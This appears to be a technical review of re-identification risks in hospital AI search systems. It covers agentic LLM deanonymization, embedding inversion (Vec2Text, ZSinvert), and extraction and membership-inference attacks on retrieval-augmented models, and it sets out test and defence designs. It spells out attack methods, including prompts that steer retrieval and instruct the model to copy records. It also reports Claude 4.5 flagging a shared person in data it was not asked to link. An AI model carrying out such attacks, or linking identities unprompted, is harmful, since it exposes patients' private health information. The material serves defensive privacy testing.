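In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic released 1,250 partly redacted interviews about how people use AI at work, including 125 with scientists. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) found that 24 of the scientists mentioned a publication, and an agent located the right publication for six of them. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Some of the publications were dissertations, which have a single author and so identify the interviewee. Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists and judged that it named nine correctly. Both counts rely on manual checks, because nobody outside Anthropic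 has a record of the interviewees' identities.

Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose identities were known because they had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the names and links, then asked the agent to identify each person. It named 226 of them correctly (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Running the agent cost between $1 and $4 per profile.

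Another experiment used a fixed list instead of the web. Given one of 987 LinkedIn profiles, the software had to find the same person among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 99% precision, an older statistical method linked 0.1% of the profiles, an embedding search linked 4.4%, and a search followed by a reasoning model linked 45.1%. Enlarging the list from 1,000 accounts to 89,000 did not protect people much, since recall at 90% precision fell only from 68.3% to 55.2%.

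In *AGENTDOXX*, the most systematic test so far, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about their work, then removed the direct identifiers. The best five of 15 configurations of models and settings gave the right name for 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. Many answers also included wrong names, but the models' confidence ratings were a good guide to which names were correct. For six of the configurations, counting only high-confidence names raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%.

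Wen and Li then masked the remaining names of people, places and organisations in 143 transcripts. After masking, 85.3% of them were still identified by at least one attacker. The sample included only transcripts that some attacker had already identified, so the figure shows how little masking helps identifiable people, not the rate for all 822. The masking tool changed only 0.42% of the characters. Most of the identifying information was in ordinary phrases, such as a description of someone's role combined with a project and the years it lasted.

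Agents sometimes link records without being asked. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave models two tables of ten records each, one anonymised and one not, with exactly one person in common. They asked an ordinary analytical question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 pointed out the shared person in 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the type of data, and GPT-5 in 0% to 25%. A clinician who asks an assistant to compare a retrieved case with a list of current patients could get the same kind of unrequested match, although ten rows with a guaranteed overlap are much easier to match than records in a hospital's index.

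Ko and colleagues had less success with real conversations. From 30 chatbot conversations that contained private matters and had names masked, an agent produced one identification that they could confirm. They could confirm it because the conversation came from their own group, which had at most 12 possible users.

### How much of this applies to patients

The people these agents named had left a public trail, most of them deliberately. Patients usually have little public text about their illness, which matters because finding the right page is the hardest part of the attack. In Wen and Li's tests, an agent gave the right name 91.2% of the time once that name had appeared in its search results, but even the best configuration's searches returned the name for only 53.3% of the interviews. If no page connects the 47-year-old woman to her illness or to anything else in her notes, a web search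 will not find her, however well the model reasons.

But her notes may describe more than her illness. Doctors often record a patient's job, family and hobbies, which can be public even when the diagnosis is not. Wen and Li found that, averaged over all configurations, high-confidence answers correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. This is probably because a professor's employer, field and publications are listed online and together identify one person. A patient who is a professor, a local politician or the owner of an unusual business may be easier to find through a sentence about work than through anything medical.

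Some models also recognised people without searching, and three of them identified the person in 15% to 28% of the interviews from what they had learned in training. This is a risk for well-known patients, but probably a small one for everyone else.

Results from fixed lists are more relevant to a hospital than results from the open web, because an employee, or a criminal with a stolen insurance file, may hold a list of named people with their medical details. The Hacker News experiment suggests that a language model could match free-text notes to such a list without anyone first converting the notes into structured data. Years of notes on each patient would also make matching easier. When Lermen and colleagues matched people by the films they discussed on Reddit, recall at 90% precision rose from 3.1% for people with one film in common to 48.1% for those with ten or more.

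The low cost of $1 to $4 per patient also applies here. Running an agent on all 200,000 patients in the fictional hospital would cost $200,000 to $800,000, but running it on the 1,000 with rare conditions would cost no more than $4,000. Someone who has copied the index can start with the records that look easiest to link.

An attacker who works through a whole index faces another difficulty, which is that many of the patients cannot be found at all. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect on precision:

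precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of patients who can be found. R is the share of those whom the attacker names correctly, and W is the share whom the attacker confuses with someone else. F is the share of unfindable patients for whom the attacker names somebody anyway. Suppose R is 50% and both W and F are 5%:

| Patients who can be found | Precision |
|---|---|
| All | 91% |
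| 1 in 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |

In the last row, the attacker names ten wrong people for every right one. These errors give the real patients some protection, but they also attribute the patients' illnesses to strangers.

A more cautious attacker could avoid most of these mistakes by naming fewer people. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their attack would still find 9% of the people who have one, at 90% precision. This probably overstates how well the attack would work. It requires a false-match rate of about one in a million, but they had only about 5,000 people without a match to test it on. Even if the attack made no mistakes on them, the true rate could be as high as 600 in a million, which would put precision below 2%.

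There appears to be no published test in which an agent with web search tried to name patients from real de-identified notes and researchers could check its answers. The closest clinical test, *PrivMeSA* (2026), counts matching patients without naming them. A language model reads every message that a medical AI system sends to its specialist models during an emergency visit. It extracts details such as demographics, vital signs, the main complaint and the number of earlier visits, even when they are scattered across several messages. Software then counts how many of the 205,504 patients in the emergency-department part of MIMIC-IV had a matching visit, and treats ten or fewer as a re-identification risk. Because the database is itself de-identified, the test can show that a description fits very few patients but not that anyone could name them.

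### Designing a test inside a hospital

A hospital is better placed than most researchers to run the missing test because it knows who its patients are. It can keep the real notes, the list of candidates and the model on its own computers, and check each answer against the key that maps patient codes to people. It still needs approval from an ethics board, and a small group should run the test, record whether each answer was right, and then discard the names.

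The test's design depends on which attacker the hospital has in mind. *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* describes a test of an anonymised trial report and distinguishes two directions of attack. An intruder can start from a known person, such as an acquaintance or a celebrity, and look for the matching record, or start from a record and look for the person. The woman's colleague would start from the person, and someone who has copied the index would probably start from a record. For each direction, the hospital should repeat the test with different sets of known facts: what a colleague would know, what an appointment list contains, and what a newspaper might report.

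The list of candidates should leave out some of the patients whose notes are being tested, so that the test can measure how often the model names the wrong person when the right one is not listed. The hospital should also run the same attack on the original notes. If the attack fails on those too, a low success rate on the de-identified notes is not evidence that they are safe. The hospital should choose the model's confidence threshold on one group of patients and measure the results on another, because picking the best of many settings after seeing the answers makes an attack look stronger than it is.

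Web search needs a separate test. An agent that searches for a patient's details sends them to a search company, so the test would itself disclose information from the notes. The hospital can instead use synthetic patients and invented web pages stored offline, though it should check that the generated text doesn't give away the answers, as may have happened with the 85 synthetic patients. It can also recruit real patients, using a consent form that should state plainly that testers will try to identify them. Li had argued that participants in the scientists' interviews might reasonably have believed the release was anonymous. After Li reported the results on those interviews, Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to public release.

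Patients with rare diseases need their own sample, large enough for a result of zero to be informative, and the hospital should report precision beside recall for each group. Suppose a test in which every patient is on the list of candidates produces these results:

| Group | Patients tested | Names given | Correct names | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare conditions | 300 | 40 | 36 | 90% | 12% |
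| Everyone else | 700 | 10 | 2 | 20% | 0.3% |

An attacker could name about 120 of the 1,000 patients with rare conditions and be fairly confident in each name, even though recall is only about 0.3% when weighted by the number of patients in the whole index. *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), which tests whether someone can link medical images to written reports, likewise measures success both on the matches an attacker would choose to act on and on average across all matches.

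A shortlist of three people that includes the patient can be nearly as harmful as the patient's name. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) proposes a test that produces a list of candidates for each de-identified case summary. The list contains the true patient with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. The hospital can withhold or further redact any document whose list is shorter than its minimum, which would be 12 to stay below the 0.09 threshold. The guarantee covers only the attacker the hospital simulated, and it holds only if the notes used to calibrate the test resemble the ones that go into the index.

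Testers should read the agent's search results as well as its answers, because a model may find the right person but withhold the name. When Wen and Li instructed the models to protect privacy, average accuracy on the 143 transcripts fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where a model gave no name, its searches had already found the right one. A hospital that counted these cases as failed identifications would underestimate what a less cautious model could do with the same notes.

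Morris and colleagues suggest using an attack to find the most revealing notes, and increasing the masking until the attack's success rate falls below a chosen limit. The hospital should then repeat the test on patients not included in earlier tests, and again when much stronger models appear. On Wen and Li's sample of 143 transcripts, GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model from April 2025, identified 42.0% with web search, while GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95.1% at its highest reasoning setting.

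## Testing whether stored embeddings reveal the notes

Linkage attacks start from readable text. Someone who obtains only the embeddings from a hospital's index, which are lists of numbers, must first turn them back into text, a step called embedding inversion. In tests on passages of a sentence or two, inversion has recovered names, ages and diagnoses, so a hospital should guard its embeddings as carefully as the notes they were made from.

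### Why embeddings seem safe to share

Many organisations rent a vector database from an outside company. In one common arrangement, the company stores only the embeddings, finds those closest to each question and returns their positions. The customer then looks up the matching text on its own computers. Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2024) write in *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* that this arrangement has led database platforms to claim that storing embeddings is safe and to encourage customers to upload private data.

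An attacker who can check guesses does not need a formula to turn an embedding back into text. Embeddings may seem to hide the notes because no simple formula reverses them. Each has a fixed length, often 768 or 1,536 numbers, however long the text is, and is designed to capture meaning rather than exact wording.

### Guessing the text and correcting the guess

Suppose an attacker has an embedding e and can use the embedding model that produced it, written φ. The attacker looks for the text x whose own embedding is most similar to e:

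x̂ = argmax cos(φ(x), e)

The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two embeddings point in exactly the same direction. Trying every possible text would take far too long, so the attack works in steps:

1. A trained model proposes a text, given e.
2. The attacker embeds the proposal.
3. A second trained model compares the two embeddings and revises the proposal to bring them closer.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the similarity stops improving.

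*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov et al., 2023) introduced this method as Vec2Text. One example reconstructs a sentence about a German glass artist. The first round gave the right name but the wrong birth date and town, with a similarity of 0.85, and the fourth round matched the sentence exactly.

Feedback from re-embedding each guess greatly improved recovery. On texts of 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the attack recovered 52.0% exactly after 50 rounds with feedback, compared with 4.2% for a version without feedback. The best setting, which also kept several candidates at each round, recovered 92%. The attack required about two days of training on four graphics processors and, at 2023 prices, about $35 to embed five million short passages.

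### Where the names in the clinical test came from

Vec2Text recovered 89% of full names from embeddings of clinical notes, but only 11% without its correction rounds. The names were fake ones that earlier researchers had inserted into MIMIC-III, a de-identified dataset, where the real names had been. Morris and colleagues cut each note to 32 tokens and kept only notes with at least one name. Vec2Text recovered 26% of these shortened notes word for word.

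The test therefore shows that a name in a short passage usually survives in the embedding, not that embeddings of properly cleaned notes reveal who the patients are. In a hospital's index, this would apply to surrogate names and any real names the detectors missed. Clinical details survived less reliably. Vec2Text did best on general words such as "transferred" and worst on specific ones such as "hypoxic", so a reconstruction could contain the patient's correct name but a garbled finding.

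### Attacks that need less access or less training

Vec2Text has to query the original embedding model at every round. Huang and colleagues removed this requirement. Their attacker has never used the hospital's model but holds some leaked passages and their embeddings. The attacker takes any public embedding model, trains a small adapter to make its output imitate the leaked embeddings, and trains a decoder to turn such embeddings into text.

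They tried this on the first sentences of MIMIC-III notes, using 4,000 leaked pairs and no inserted names:

| Detail in the sentence | Recovered by the new attack | Recovered by a decoder trained only on the leaked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98.8% | 7.8% |
| Sex | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Disease | 79.1% | 19.4% |
| Symptom | 79.5% | 22.2% |
| Medical history | 65.4% | 17.5% |

This result is more relevant to a de-identified index than the 89% figure because it concerns quasi-identifiers that de-identification leaves in place. The first sentence of a note often gives the patient's age, sex and main problem, which is most of what the 47-year-old woman's colleague would need. However, such sentences tend to be formulaic, and the leaked pairs came from the same collection as the targets. An attacker with pairs from another hospital might do worse. Huang and colleagues also found that their attack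 worked less well on longer sentences.

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes ZSinvert, a later attack that requires much less training. ZSinvert has an ordinary language model write a text token by token and keeps the candidates whose embeddings are closest to the target. The language model then rephrases the best candidate, and the search repeats. An optional correction model takes ten minutes to train and works for any embedding model. The attack still needs to query the original embedding model.

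ZSinvert took about 30 seconds per embedding to reconstruct Enron corporate emails on one graphics processor. The reconstructions were often ungrammatical, but GPT-4 judged that 82% to 92% of them leaked information about the original. This test was lenient, because it counted a leak of any information.

At 30 seconds per embedding, inverting one for each of the fictional hospital's 200,000 patients would take 69 days on one processor. An attacker could save most of that time by embedding the name of a rare condition, searching for the closest matches, and inverting only those. Inverting one embedding for each of 1,000 patients with rare conditions would take about eight hours.

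Attackers still need something besides the embeddings. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares the published methods, including the training-free Zero2Text (2026), and finds that all of them require either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. A hospital that uses a public or commercial embedding model should assume that attackers can access it.

### Newer commercial models and longer passages

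For a newer paper, *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) retrained Vec2Text for each of two commercial embedding models and ran it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, about one short sentence. It recovered 47.4% of 800 health-related instructions exactly from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and 31.6% from Mistral's mistral-embed, not counting differences in capitalization or surrounding spaces.

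These instructions were requests that people might type into a chatbot, not clinical notes. Many probably used stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which are easy to guess. The rate for OpenAI's model was 24.5% on general instructions. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often the attack recovered names, numbers or other sensitive details.

The fall from 92% to 47.4% also does not show that newer models are safer. Elaasar and Lopes used at most five correction rounds and followed only one candidate at a time. When they tested GTR-base, the older model behind the 92% figure, they recovered only 9.0% of short Wikipedia passages. The training texts also differed, but the gap between 9.0% and 92% is large enough to suggest that results from a modest attack can greatly understate what a more thorough one would recover.

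Much less is known about passages as long as those in a hospital index. Morris and colleagues exactly recovered 60.9% of texts with about 32 tokens from an older OpenAI model's embeddings, but only 8.0% of texts averaging 81 tokens. Reconstructions of the longer texts still contained many of the original words, averaging 84 on a 0-to-100 score for shared tokens. Scores were around 60 to 65 on medical texts of about 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. ZSinvert scored about 50 at every length from 16 to 128 tokens.

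None of these studies went beyond 128 tokens, and none tested clinical notes longer than 32 tokens or a single sentence. An index passage of several paragraphs is probably much harder to reconstruct in full. But an attacker may need only an age and a rare diagnosis, and word-overlap scores do not show whether those details were recovered, since many of the shared words are common ones. Indexes that store a separate embedding for every token are a different case. *ctELM* (2026), a paper on decoding embeddings of clinical trials, cites earlier work that recovered text from such embeddings.

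### What an attacker gains

Inversion can return only what was in the text when the hospital computed the embedding. How much it adds therefore depends on what else the attacker holds:

| What the attacker has | What inversion can add |
|---|---|
| Cleaned passages and their embeddings | Nothing, because the attacker can already read the text |
| Only the embeddings of cleaned passages | Quasi-identifiers, surrogates and any names the detectors missed |
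| Only embeddings computed before cleaning | All the above, plus the names, dates and numbers that the hospital later removed |
| Cleaned passages with embeddings computed before cleaning | The removed identifiers |
| Embeddings of clinicians' questions | Whatever the clinician typed, possibly including a current patient's name |

The fourth case may be the most dangerous, because the attacker would not need to reconstruct the whole passage. With a list of patients, the attacker could replace [PERSON] with each name in turn, embed the result and see which name brings it closest to the stored embedding. A hospital can create this problem by accident if it removes names it had missed from the text but forgets to recompute the embeddings.

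A hospital might also be tempted to embed the original notes because cleaning them can make search worse. Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, found that blanking out sensitive words before embedding lowered a search score on financial questions from 33.6 to 21.2. The blanked words may well have been what people were searching for. A patient's name does little to help a clinician find similar cases, so cleaning should harm search less in a hospital.

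An outside database company receives an embedding of each question a clinician asks. These questions are often short, which makes their embeddings easier to invert. This is another reason to remove names from a question before searching.

### Protections and their effect on search

The simplest protection is to add a little random noise to every number in the embedding. Three newer methods try to lose less of the meaning:

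- Concept-targeted noise. Tsai and colleagues compare embeddings of sentences with and without a chosen kind of detail, such as ages, to learn which numbers in the embedding change most. They then add more noise to those numbers and less to the rest.
- Trained projection. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Privacy Risks in LLM Embeddings from Embedding Inversion*, train a network to convert each embedding into a new one that is hard to invert but still works for chosen tasks.
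- Shadow queries. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, have a language model write questions that each document could answer. The database stores the embeddings of ten such questions in place of the document's own.

| Protection | Tested by | Recovered without it | Recovered with it | Search quality kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light, even noise | Feng and colleagues | 94% | 37% | 97% |
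| Shadow queries | Feng and colleagues | 94% | 26% | 99% |
| Stronger, even noise | Tsai and colleagues | 88% | 30% | 86% |
| Concept-targeted noise | Tsai and colleagues | 88% | 12% | 94% |
| Trained projection | Liu and colleagues | 98–99% | 3–4% | 98–100% |

The first four rows use short texts from NFCorpus, a medical search collection, and the last uses general question matching. Tsai and colleagues counted only sensitive words, while the others measured overlap across all words, so the rows can be compared only within each study.

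Light noise protects embeddings less than the table suggests. Feng and colleagues tested it against a version of Vec2Text trained on clean embeddings. When Zhang and colleagues used ZSinvert on embeddings with the same amount of noise, its word-overlap scores stayed at about 50 to 60, almost the same as without noise. Ten times as much noise lowered the scores to between 30 and 38 but made the embeddings useless for search.

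The only results on clinical notes are for concept-targeted noise. On sentences from MIMIC-III, it reduced recovery of the patient's sex from 88% to 28% and of diseases from 70% to 18%. Evenly spread noise at the same setting reduced them to 43% and 23%. In one example, both kinds of noise hid the age of a 68-year-old man, but the reconstruction kept 62% of the original's semantic similarity with targeted noise and 11% with evenly spread noise. The higher similarity is good for search, but the reconstruction with targeted noise still described a white man with diabetes.

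The 28% for sex is how often the correct word appeared in the reconstruction. It does not measure how well an attacker could work out a patient's sex, which a guess would get right about half the time. The method is fast, taking 48 microseconds per embedding compared with 40 for even noise, but Tsai and colleagues did not test search on the clinical notes. A hospital that used it to hide diagnoses would also make patients with those diagnoses harder to find.

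Trained projection has the best results, but its test data were the least relevant and included no clinical notes. It increased training time by 1.6 to 3.4 times and worked less well on embedding models it had not been trained on. The hospital would also have to convert every question with the same network.

In similar-patient search, shadow queries can reveal the details that the hospital wants to protect. A good question for finding the 47-year-old woman's record would mention her condition and perhaps her age, so inverting it would reveal them. When the attacker knew about the method and tried to combine several questions, average word overlap rose from 27% to 34%. The method also doesn't hide what the clinician asks.

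Encryption protects embeddings on a stolen disk or in an intercepted transfer, but an ordinary database has to decrypt them to compare them. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers but usually requires much more computation, and none of these studies measured how much a hospital-sized index would need. Multiplying every embedding by a secret number is not a substitute for encryption because, as Feng and colleagues point out, rescaling the embeddings to a standard length undoes the multiplication.

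For most hospitals, the safest choice is to keep the index in-house, under the same access rules and deletion schedule as the notes. Insiders could still invert the embeddings, but those who can already read the cleaned text would gain nothing by doing so. If an outside company must hold the embeddings, the hospital should treat this as sharing the cleaned notes themselves. Noise or projection can then serve as extra protection.

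### Testing an index

A hospital can check its own embeddings in five steps:

1. Take a random sample of cleaned passages, embed them again with the same model and settings, and compare the results with the stored embeddings. If the hospital adds no noise, the similarity should be almost exactly 1. A lower value may mean that someone computed the stored embedding from an earlier, less thoroughly cleaned version.
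2. Write synthetic notes in the hospital's usual style, with invented names, ages and rare diagnoses, and embed them both as single sentences and at the length the index really uses. Synthetic notes are particularly important if an outside company runs the embedding model, because the attack sends that company guesses that get closer and closer to the original text.
3. Attack these embeddings with a training-free method and with a version of Vec2Text trained for the hospital's model. Elaasar and Lopes needed about 62 hours on five graphics processors to train theirs for OpenAI's model. Run the same attacks on embeddings shuffled between notes, to see how many details the attacker's model gets right by guessing.
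4. Count the names, ages, diagnoses and dates recovered at each length, rather than relying on a score for overall similarity. Then work out how many patients in the index would fit the recovered details if the notes were real.
5. If the hospital uses noise or another protection, retrain the attack on protected embeddings and repeat the test. Have clinicians check that searches still return useful cases, and run all five steps again whenever the embedding model changes.

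## Testing what questions to the system can bring out

Most people who use a hospital's assistant see only its answers, not its embeddings or database, so the hospital also needs to test what those answers reveal. A user might get the system to reproduce stored records (extraction), find out whether a particular person's record is in the index (membership inference), or learn recognisable details from the answer to an ordinary clinical question (contextual leakage). Researchers have done all three in experiments, but none of the experiments searched an index of de-identified hospital notes.

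### Copying records out of the index

To extract records, an attacker has to influence both the search and the model. Each question therefore contains text that steers the search towards part of the index, usually followed by an instruction telling the model to reproduce what the search returned. The attacker repeats this many times, changing the text to reach records that earlier questions missed.

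Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, compared six ways of writing such questions. They used four collections: Enron emails, Harry Potter text, Pokémon descriptions, and patient-doctor exchanges from HealthCareMagic, an online medical advice service. To score the search, they divided the number of different records retrieved by the total number of passages retrieved, so repeats lowered the score. If the hospital's assistant adds five passages to each prompt, an attacker who asks 200 questions retrieves 1,000 passages, and a score of 25% means that 250 of them are different.

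In the attack with the highest average score, 60.9%, the attacker looks for regions of the index far from anything already retrieved and assembles strings of words whose embeddings fall there. This worked well only when the attacker used the same embedding model as the target system, and the strings did not read like natural language. In another attack, IKEA, the attacker asks ordinary-sounding questions about topics in the collection. IKEA scored only 24.5% but worked about as well whichever embedding model the attacker used.

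Qi and colleagues also tried four defences, and no single one stopped every attack:

| Defence | Effect when the attacker demands copying | Effect on IKEA's ordinary-sounding questions |
|---|---|---|
| A model screens questions and refuses suspicious ones | Blocked most questions | Almost none |
| The search drops passages that are not similar enough to the question | Large for artificial strings, smaller for natural sentences | Small at moderate settings |
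| An instruction tells the model not to reveal private text | Less copying | Little |
| An instruction tells the model to summarise only what the question needs | Less copying | Reduced an overlap that was already small |

Requiring a minimum similarity of 0.5 or more stopped nearly every attack, but it also made the search miss many records it should have found. The benefit of summarising varied a lot. For one attack, summarising cut the score for word overlap between the answers and the retrieved text from 100 to 4 on Vietnamese medical questions and answers, but only from 61 to 36 on Chinese doctor–patient dialogues.

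Word overlap is also a poor measure of re-identification risk. With no defence in place, IKEA's overlap score was below 2 in both languages because the model paraphrased the records. But a paraphrase that mentions a 47-year-old woman, her rare condition and her two admissions reveals the same quasi-identifiers as a direct quotation. A hospital should count the identifying details in the model's answers, whether they are quoted or paraphrased.

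A search for similar patients is particularly hard to defend because clinicians normally use it by typing in a case, and an invented case with a rare diagnosis looks just like a real one. If the interface also displays the retrieved records, as MED-COPILOT does, the user doesn't need to trick the model. The most useful extraction test for a hospital is therefore to have testers ask plausible questions from one account for a week and count how many different patients' records they retrieve. Limits on access are likely to reduce that number more than instructions to the model would.

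The way a hospital stores its notes also affects how much private information attackers can extract. When Qi and colleagues converted documents into short statements linking two things, such as a patient and a drug, attackers obtained more private information for each word they retrieved. They obtained the least from fixed-length passages, partly because these break up the narrative and repeat text where they overlap. A hospital that restructures its notes to improve search should repeat the extraction test afterwards.

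A more capable model is not necessarily safer. When the attacker demanded retrieved text, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini copied it more faithfully than small Llama and Qwen models did. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the GPT models' better instruction-following.

### Adding noise while the model writes

Another defence changes how the model chooses its words. A language model writes one token at a time, scoring every possible next token and favouring the highest. *Privacy-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to these scores. It adds very little when one token scores far above the rest, and more when the model is uncertain or has only just begun its answer. The method needs no retraining, but the hospital must be able to alter the scores, which usually means running the model itself.

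They sent 250 extraction prompts to each of two small models, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, with three retrieved records in each prompt. These are the results on HealthCareMagic:

| Protection | Repeated passages, Pythia-6.9B | Repeated passages, Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 264 | 235 |
| Summarise records before the model sees them | 150 | 188 |
| Retrieve only records close to the question | 140 | 178 |
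| Same amount of noise on every token | 135 | 172 |
| Privacy-aware decoding | 127 | 168 |

Privacy-aware decoding roughly halved the copying on one model and cut it by 29% on the other. Uniform noise did almost as well, so most of the gain came from simply adding noise. Wang and colleagues say the figures in the table count prompts, but one figure is 264 and they sent only 250 prompts, so the figures probably count repeated passages. A clearer measure is the number of retrieved records, out of 750, that each model copied from. It fell from 167 to 107 for Pythia-6.9B and from 167 to 120 for Llama2-7B, so a determined user could still obtain a good deal of text.

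These dialogues came from an online advice service, where a typical entry is one patient's question and a doctor's reply. A hospital, by contrast, may hold years of notes on one patient, many of which repeat the same facts. If noise prevents the model from copying a diagnosis from one note, the model may still copy it from another.

The method may also add noise in the wrong places. It adds the least noise to confident predictions, and a model's predictions are often very confident when it is copying text from its prompt. Wang and colleagues based their rule on earlier research into models that had memorised their training data, where uncertain predictions seemed riskier, but that pattern may not hold for copying from a prompt.

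Wang and colleagues also report a privacy guarantee based on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a system releases. A parameter called epsilon sets the limit, and smaller values are stricter. The guarantee covers only the tokens that received extra noise. They acknowledge that their epsilon is not a worst-case limit, because the amount of noise depends on the private records. In tests with Llama2-7B, the two strictest settings stopped all copying but made the text unusable.

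Wang and colleagues measured answer quality by how predictable the text was to a language model. This score can improve when a model stops copying awkward phrases from the records, but it does not measure medical accuracy. A hospital that adds noise should have clinicians check doses, negations and test results, where one wrong word can change the meaning.

### Finding out whether someone's record is in the index

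An attacker can sometimes tell whether a record is in the index without seeing any of it. If the record is there, a question based on its details will usually retrieve it, and the answer will contain specifics that the model could not have produced without it. If the record is absent, the model draws on similar patients' records, gives general advice or responds that it cannot answer.

Being in an HIV clinic's index can by itself reveal a person's diagnosis, but how much an attacker learns from a membership test depends on how often the test is wrong. Suppose a relative thinks there is a 1% chance that someone attends the clinic. If the test is right 75% of the time, both for people in the index and for people outside it, a positive result raises that estimate only to about 3%, because non-patients greatly outnumber patients and so account for most positive results. If the test instead detects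 78% of the records in the index and wrongly flags only 1% of those outside it, a positive result raises the estimate to about 44%. Published attacks include some near each of these levels of accuracy.

Gao, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *DCMI*, describe an attack that needs two questions. The attacker asks the system to confirm a text, then asks again after replacing about 6% of its words with ones that contradict the original. If the text is in the index, the system tends to confirm the original and reject the altered version. If only similar texts are there, it tends to give the same reply to both. The score is:

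score = f(q) − f(q′)

Here q is the original question, q′ is the altered one, and f is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A score of 1 suggests that the text is in the index. Comparing the two replies removes much of the effect of similar records, which caused errors in earlier attacks.

The attack was right 94% of the time in its most favourable test, where the attacker could see the model's probabilities for each answer and already held part of the index, but most users have neither. When the attacker had only the model's answers, accuracy on HealthCareMagic dialogues was 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Gao and colleagues also loaded the dialogues into two widely available RAG platforms, where accuracy was 74% on MaxKB and 62% on Dify.

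Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, reached much higher accuracy with an attack called MEntA. A language model writes five questions about different parts of the target document, and the attacker puts a short summary of the document before each one to help the search find it. Software then splits each answer into separate claims and checks whether the document supports them. The membership score is:

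score = (supported answers − refusals) / number of questions

An answer counts as supported if the document backs at least one claim in the answer. If four of the five answers are supported and the system declines to answer the fifth question, the score is (4 − 1)/5, or 0.6. Scores were mostly positive for documents in the index and mostly negative for absent ones.

Nguyen and colleagues tested MEntA on three public collections of scientific and medical literature, each with 1,000 documents in the index and 1,000 left out. They used AUC, on a scale from 0 to 1, to measure how well the scores separated stored documents from absent ones. The best result was 0.991, on scientific papers with the model Phi4-14B. The worst was 0.757, on Covid-19 literature with the smaller Gemma2-2B. On medical and nutrition documents with Phi4-14B, the attack found 78% of the stored documents and wrongly flagged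 1% of the absent ones. This is the stronger of the two tests in the clinic example.

When the researchers switched off retrieval but kept the same questions, the AUC fell to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. This confirms that the signal came from the stored documents, not from the summary or the model's training. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek and Yun, 2025) examines the equivalent risk for a model trained on health records, and its early results show limited but measurable leakage. A retrieval index may be easier to attack than a trained model because the record itself enters the prompt.

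### What the attacker must already know

Both attacks require the text of the record. The DCMI attacker submits it for confirmation, and the MEntA attacker uses all of it to write the questions and check the answers. The 47-year-old woman's colleague, who knows only a few facts about her, could not carry out either attack as published. Someone such as a former partner, an insurer or a doctor at another hospital could do so with a copy of her discharge letter.

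If someone confirms that the letter is in a de-identified index, the match also shows which anonymous record belongs to the woman. The former partner already knows the diagnosis in the letter, but learns something new if the answers go on to describe her second admission, which the letter doesn't mention. A hospital should therefore have testers who hold one document about a patient try to obtain facts from her other documents.

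Vaguer knowledge weakens the attack. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced MEntA's questions with general ones on the same topic, the AUC fell by 0.11 to 0.21, depending on the collection. Even then, the attacker used the full document to score the answers, so these results do not show how well someone with only three or four facts would do. For a rare disease, a few facts might be enough, because only a handful of records could produce a matching answer.

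None of these experiments used de-identified records. Removing identifiers would make some questions fail, because the attacker's copy contains a real name and real dates while the index contains surrogates and shifted dates. The system might even reject a true record because the dates disagree. An attacker could avoid this by leaving names and dates out of the questions. The diagnosis, symptoms, treatment and test results would still match, and these details are the most likely to distinguish one patient's notes from another's. Removing identifiers is therefore probably less effective against attackers who leave out names and dates than against those who include them.

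The evidence on defences is inconsistent. Gao and colleagues had a model reword each question before the search, which cut DCMI's AUC from 0.75 to 0.56, close to guessing. When Nguyen and colleagues tried rewording against DCMI on medical documents, its AUC rose slightly, from 0.83 to 0.84. The two studies used different models and documents, and may have reworded questions differently, so a hospital cannot assume this defence will work on its own system. On the same medical documents, MEntA's AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.98 with rewording and to 0.91 with noise in the output.

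Gao and colleagues had more success when they converted the retrieved records into short statements of how things are related, which reduced DCMI's AUC to 0.52. However, Qi and colleagues found that extraction became more efficient when similar statements formed the index. Both results are possible because the conversion removes the exact wording that DCMI relies on but keeps the private facts. A hospital that tested only for membership inference could therefore conclude that the conversion had worked and not notice that it had made extraction more efficient.

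The questions are also hard to detect. On the medical documents, a GPT-4 filter flagged only 6% of MEntA's questions. A second detector, which looks for questions unusually close to a single document, flagged 74% of them but also 60% of ordinary questions. It would probably raise even more false alarms in a similar-patient search, where the clinician wants a close match to one record.

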